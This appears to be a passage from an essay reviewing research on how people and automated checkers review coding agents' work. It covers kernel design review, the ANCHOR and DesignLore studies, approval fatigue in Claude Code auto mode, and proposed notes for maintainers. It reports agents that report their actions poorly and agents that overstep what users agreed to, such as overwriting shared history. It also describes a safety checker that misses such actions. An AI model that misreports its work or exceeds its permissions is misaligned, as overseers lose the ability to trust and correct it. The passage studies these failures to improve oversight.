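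A human reviewer does not automatically do better. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that had to clear old data from a large block of memory. Of the two existing functions that could do this, one is faster and the other pauses regularly so that the computer can do other work. The better choice depends on the block's size and the system's configuration. Reviewers had discussed the same trade-off in April 2025 about a different patch. A newcomer who had missed that discussion could read the new patch carefully, find that it cleared the memory correctly and approve it.

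Without an independent sign of success, judging the work takes the same knowledge as doing it, as in the experimenter's regress. A second reviewer therefore helps only if they have that knowledge. Even acceptance by experts is an uncertain sign of success. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because closer checking found mistakes in that change.

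Some faults do show up independently, but often after the maintainer has approved the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 accepted changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program on its main task. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. When accepted, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others.

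### Widening what can be checked

The finished code does not show how an agent went about its work, which Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) also checked in *ANCHOR*. They collected instructions, review comments and complaints that developers had given to coding agents, and sorted the requirements into 78 types. A language model then wrote 2,836 constraints of these types for 358 tasks. For example, an agent might have to reproduce a bug before fixing it, edit only one folder, and report which commands it ran. The constraints themselves are therefore not real requests, although five engineers judged 96% of a sample to be realistic.

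Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the ten models, followed 70.1% of the constraints but met every requirement on only 19.0% of the tasks. The second figure is low largely because each task had about ten checks. If failures had been independent, the model's overall pass rate of 69% would have produced a perfect record on only about 3% of tasks (0.69^9.6 ≈ 0.03), so its mistakes were concentrated in some tasks. The 19.0% figure also counts a task as failed if the agent broke a lower-priority constraint to keep a higher-priority one, even when the instruction gave that order of priority.

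Across seven of the models, agents did worst on reporting, where they followed 41.0% of the constraints on average, compared with 66.6% for limits on what they could change. Poor reporting is a particular problem for maintainers, who depend on the report for anything the code does not show. Automated judges were also more lenient than engineers when an agent acknowledged a constraint in its report without acting on it.

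All of ANCHOR's constraints appear in the instructions, so it tests whether agents obey stated requirements, not whether they recover unstated ones. A team could still go through the 78 types to find requirements it has forgotten to state.

Zhou and colleagues looked for standards that the task doesn't state. They had language models analyse 600 review discussions about the Linux kernel's memory management. About 60% of the discussions involved a choice between workable designs, and about 34% raised a problem for which an earlier discussion offered a useful precedent.

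They then built DesignLore, which turns old discussions into records of the problem, the options, the arguments and the decision. When a new change arrives, an agent looks for records about similar code, lists possible concerns and checks whether the old reasons still apply. The researchers tested it on 72 sets of changes in which human reviewers had raised 79 trade-offs. The precision and recall in the table measure how well each system's concerns match these trade-offs, with half credit for partial matches.

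| Reviewing system | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| OpenCode with similar old emails | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.211 |
| Sashiko, the Linux Foundation's own AI reviewer | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| DesignLore | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

The best system missed more than half of the trade-offs, and most of its concerns matched none of the reviewers'. Some of those concerns may have been valid, since reviewers don't mention everything.

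It is also unclear how much the history itself helped. Giving OpenCode the organised records without the procedure for planning and checking concerns raised its F1 only from 0.173 to 0.192. Adding the procedure raised it to 0.259. The procedure alone might have produced much of the gain, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it without the records.

Processing 8,382 old discussions cost about $325, so a project with good archives could afford to try this. The kernel is unusually well suited to it because its developers argue in public by email, but the payment team's archive would contain nothing about a design that two colleagues agreed on over lunch.

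### What 93% approval shows

People also review an agent's actions while it works, by approving or refusing its requests to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

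A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If only one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99% of requests. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests users should have refused.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence of fatigue. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and someone with live customer data at stake might check more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

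Anyone could have recognised these commands as dangerous without knowing the project. But a request to delete a database index that looks redundant seems harmless unless the user knows that the month-end report needs it, so paying attention would not be enough to spot the danger.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully than commands, or they may disagree with plans more often. Either way, a plan describes the work in terms that users can compare with what they wanted.

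An automatic checker doesn't get tired, but it still has to infer what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its checker missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

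### What to give a reviewer

Reviewers could use more than the code and a summary. Suppose an agent adds gift vouchers to the online shop's payment program. An invented note to the maintainer might read:

- Assumption: vouchers belong in the list of everything that changes what a customer owes.
- Evidence: discounts and refunds both use this list. No document requires it, and a search found no exceptions.
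- Failed attempt: the first version stored vouchers separately. It passed every test, but the sales report left them out.

The colleague who designed the list could confirm the assumption in seconds. A newcomer would at least learn that there had been a choice, and could ask that colleague about it. But the note can include only assumptions the agent knows it has made, so the agent that left out PRAXIS's example of a question template would have had nothing to report.

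Researchers have tested parts of this idea, mostly without human reviewers:

| What the reviewer gets | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's assumptions | Anthropic's checker did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and tool results | Whether a short list of assumptions helps people |
| Evidence for each inferred rule | DesignLore's AI reviewers did better with precedents and a procedure for checking them | Whether human reviewers decide better with it |
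| Failed attempts | In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the number of commits in a change was the clearest sign of a later fix | Whether reviewers who see the record catch more mistakes |
| A measurement to run again | *Merged, Not Measured* recommends this for speed improvements | Whether it changes what maintainers accept |

Anthropic suspects its checker did worse partly because the agent's account influenced its judgment. A list of assumptions could mislead a maintainer in the same way, especially if it is well written. Each entry should therefore point to something the maintainer can open or run, such as the code for discounts.

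Lu and colleagues run the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail because it still has the problem. This check needs almost no knowledge of the project. Among the accepted speed improvements in *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests passed on the old code in 17 of 28 cases. That is normal for tests that check whether a faster program still gives the same answers, but they don't show a maintainer that the program is faster.

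A record of failed attempts would show reviewers how hard the job was, as Collins's second-order measure of skill was meant to do for physicists. The link between commits and later fixes makes this plausible, though a cautious agent that saves its work often can also produce a long series of commits.

Researchers could test whether such notes work by planting violations of unwritten rules in some changes, then giving maintainers the same changes with and without the notes. They would count how many violations the maintainers caught and how many good changes they rejected, and measure how long the reviews took. Some of the reviewers should be new to the project, since people who already know its conventions need the notes least.
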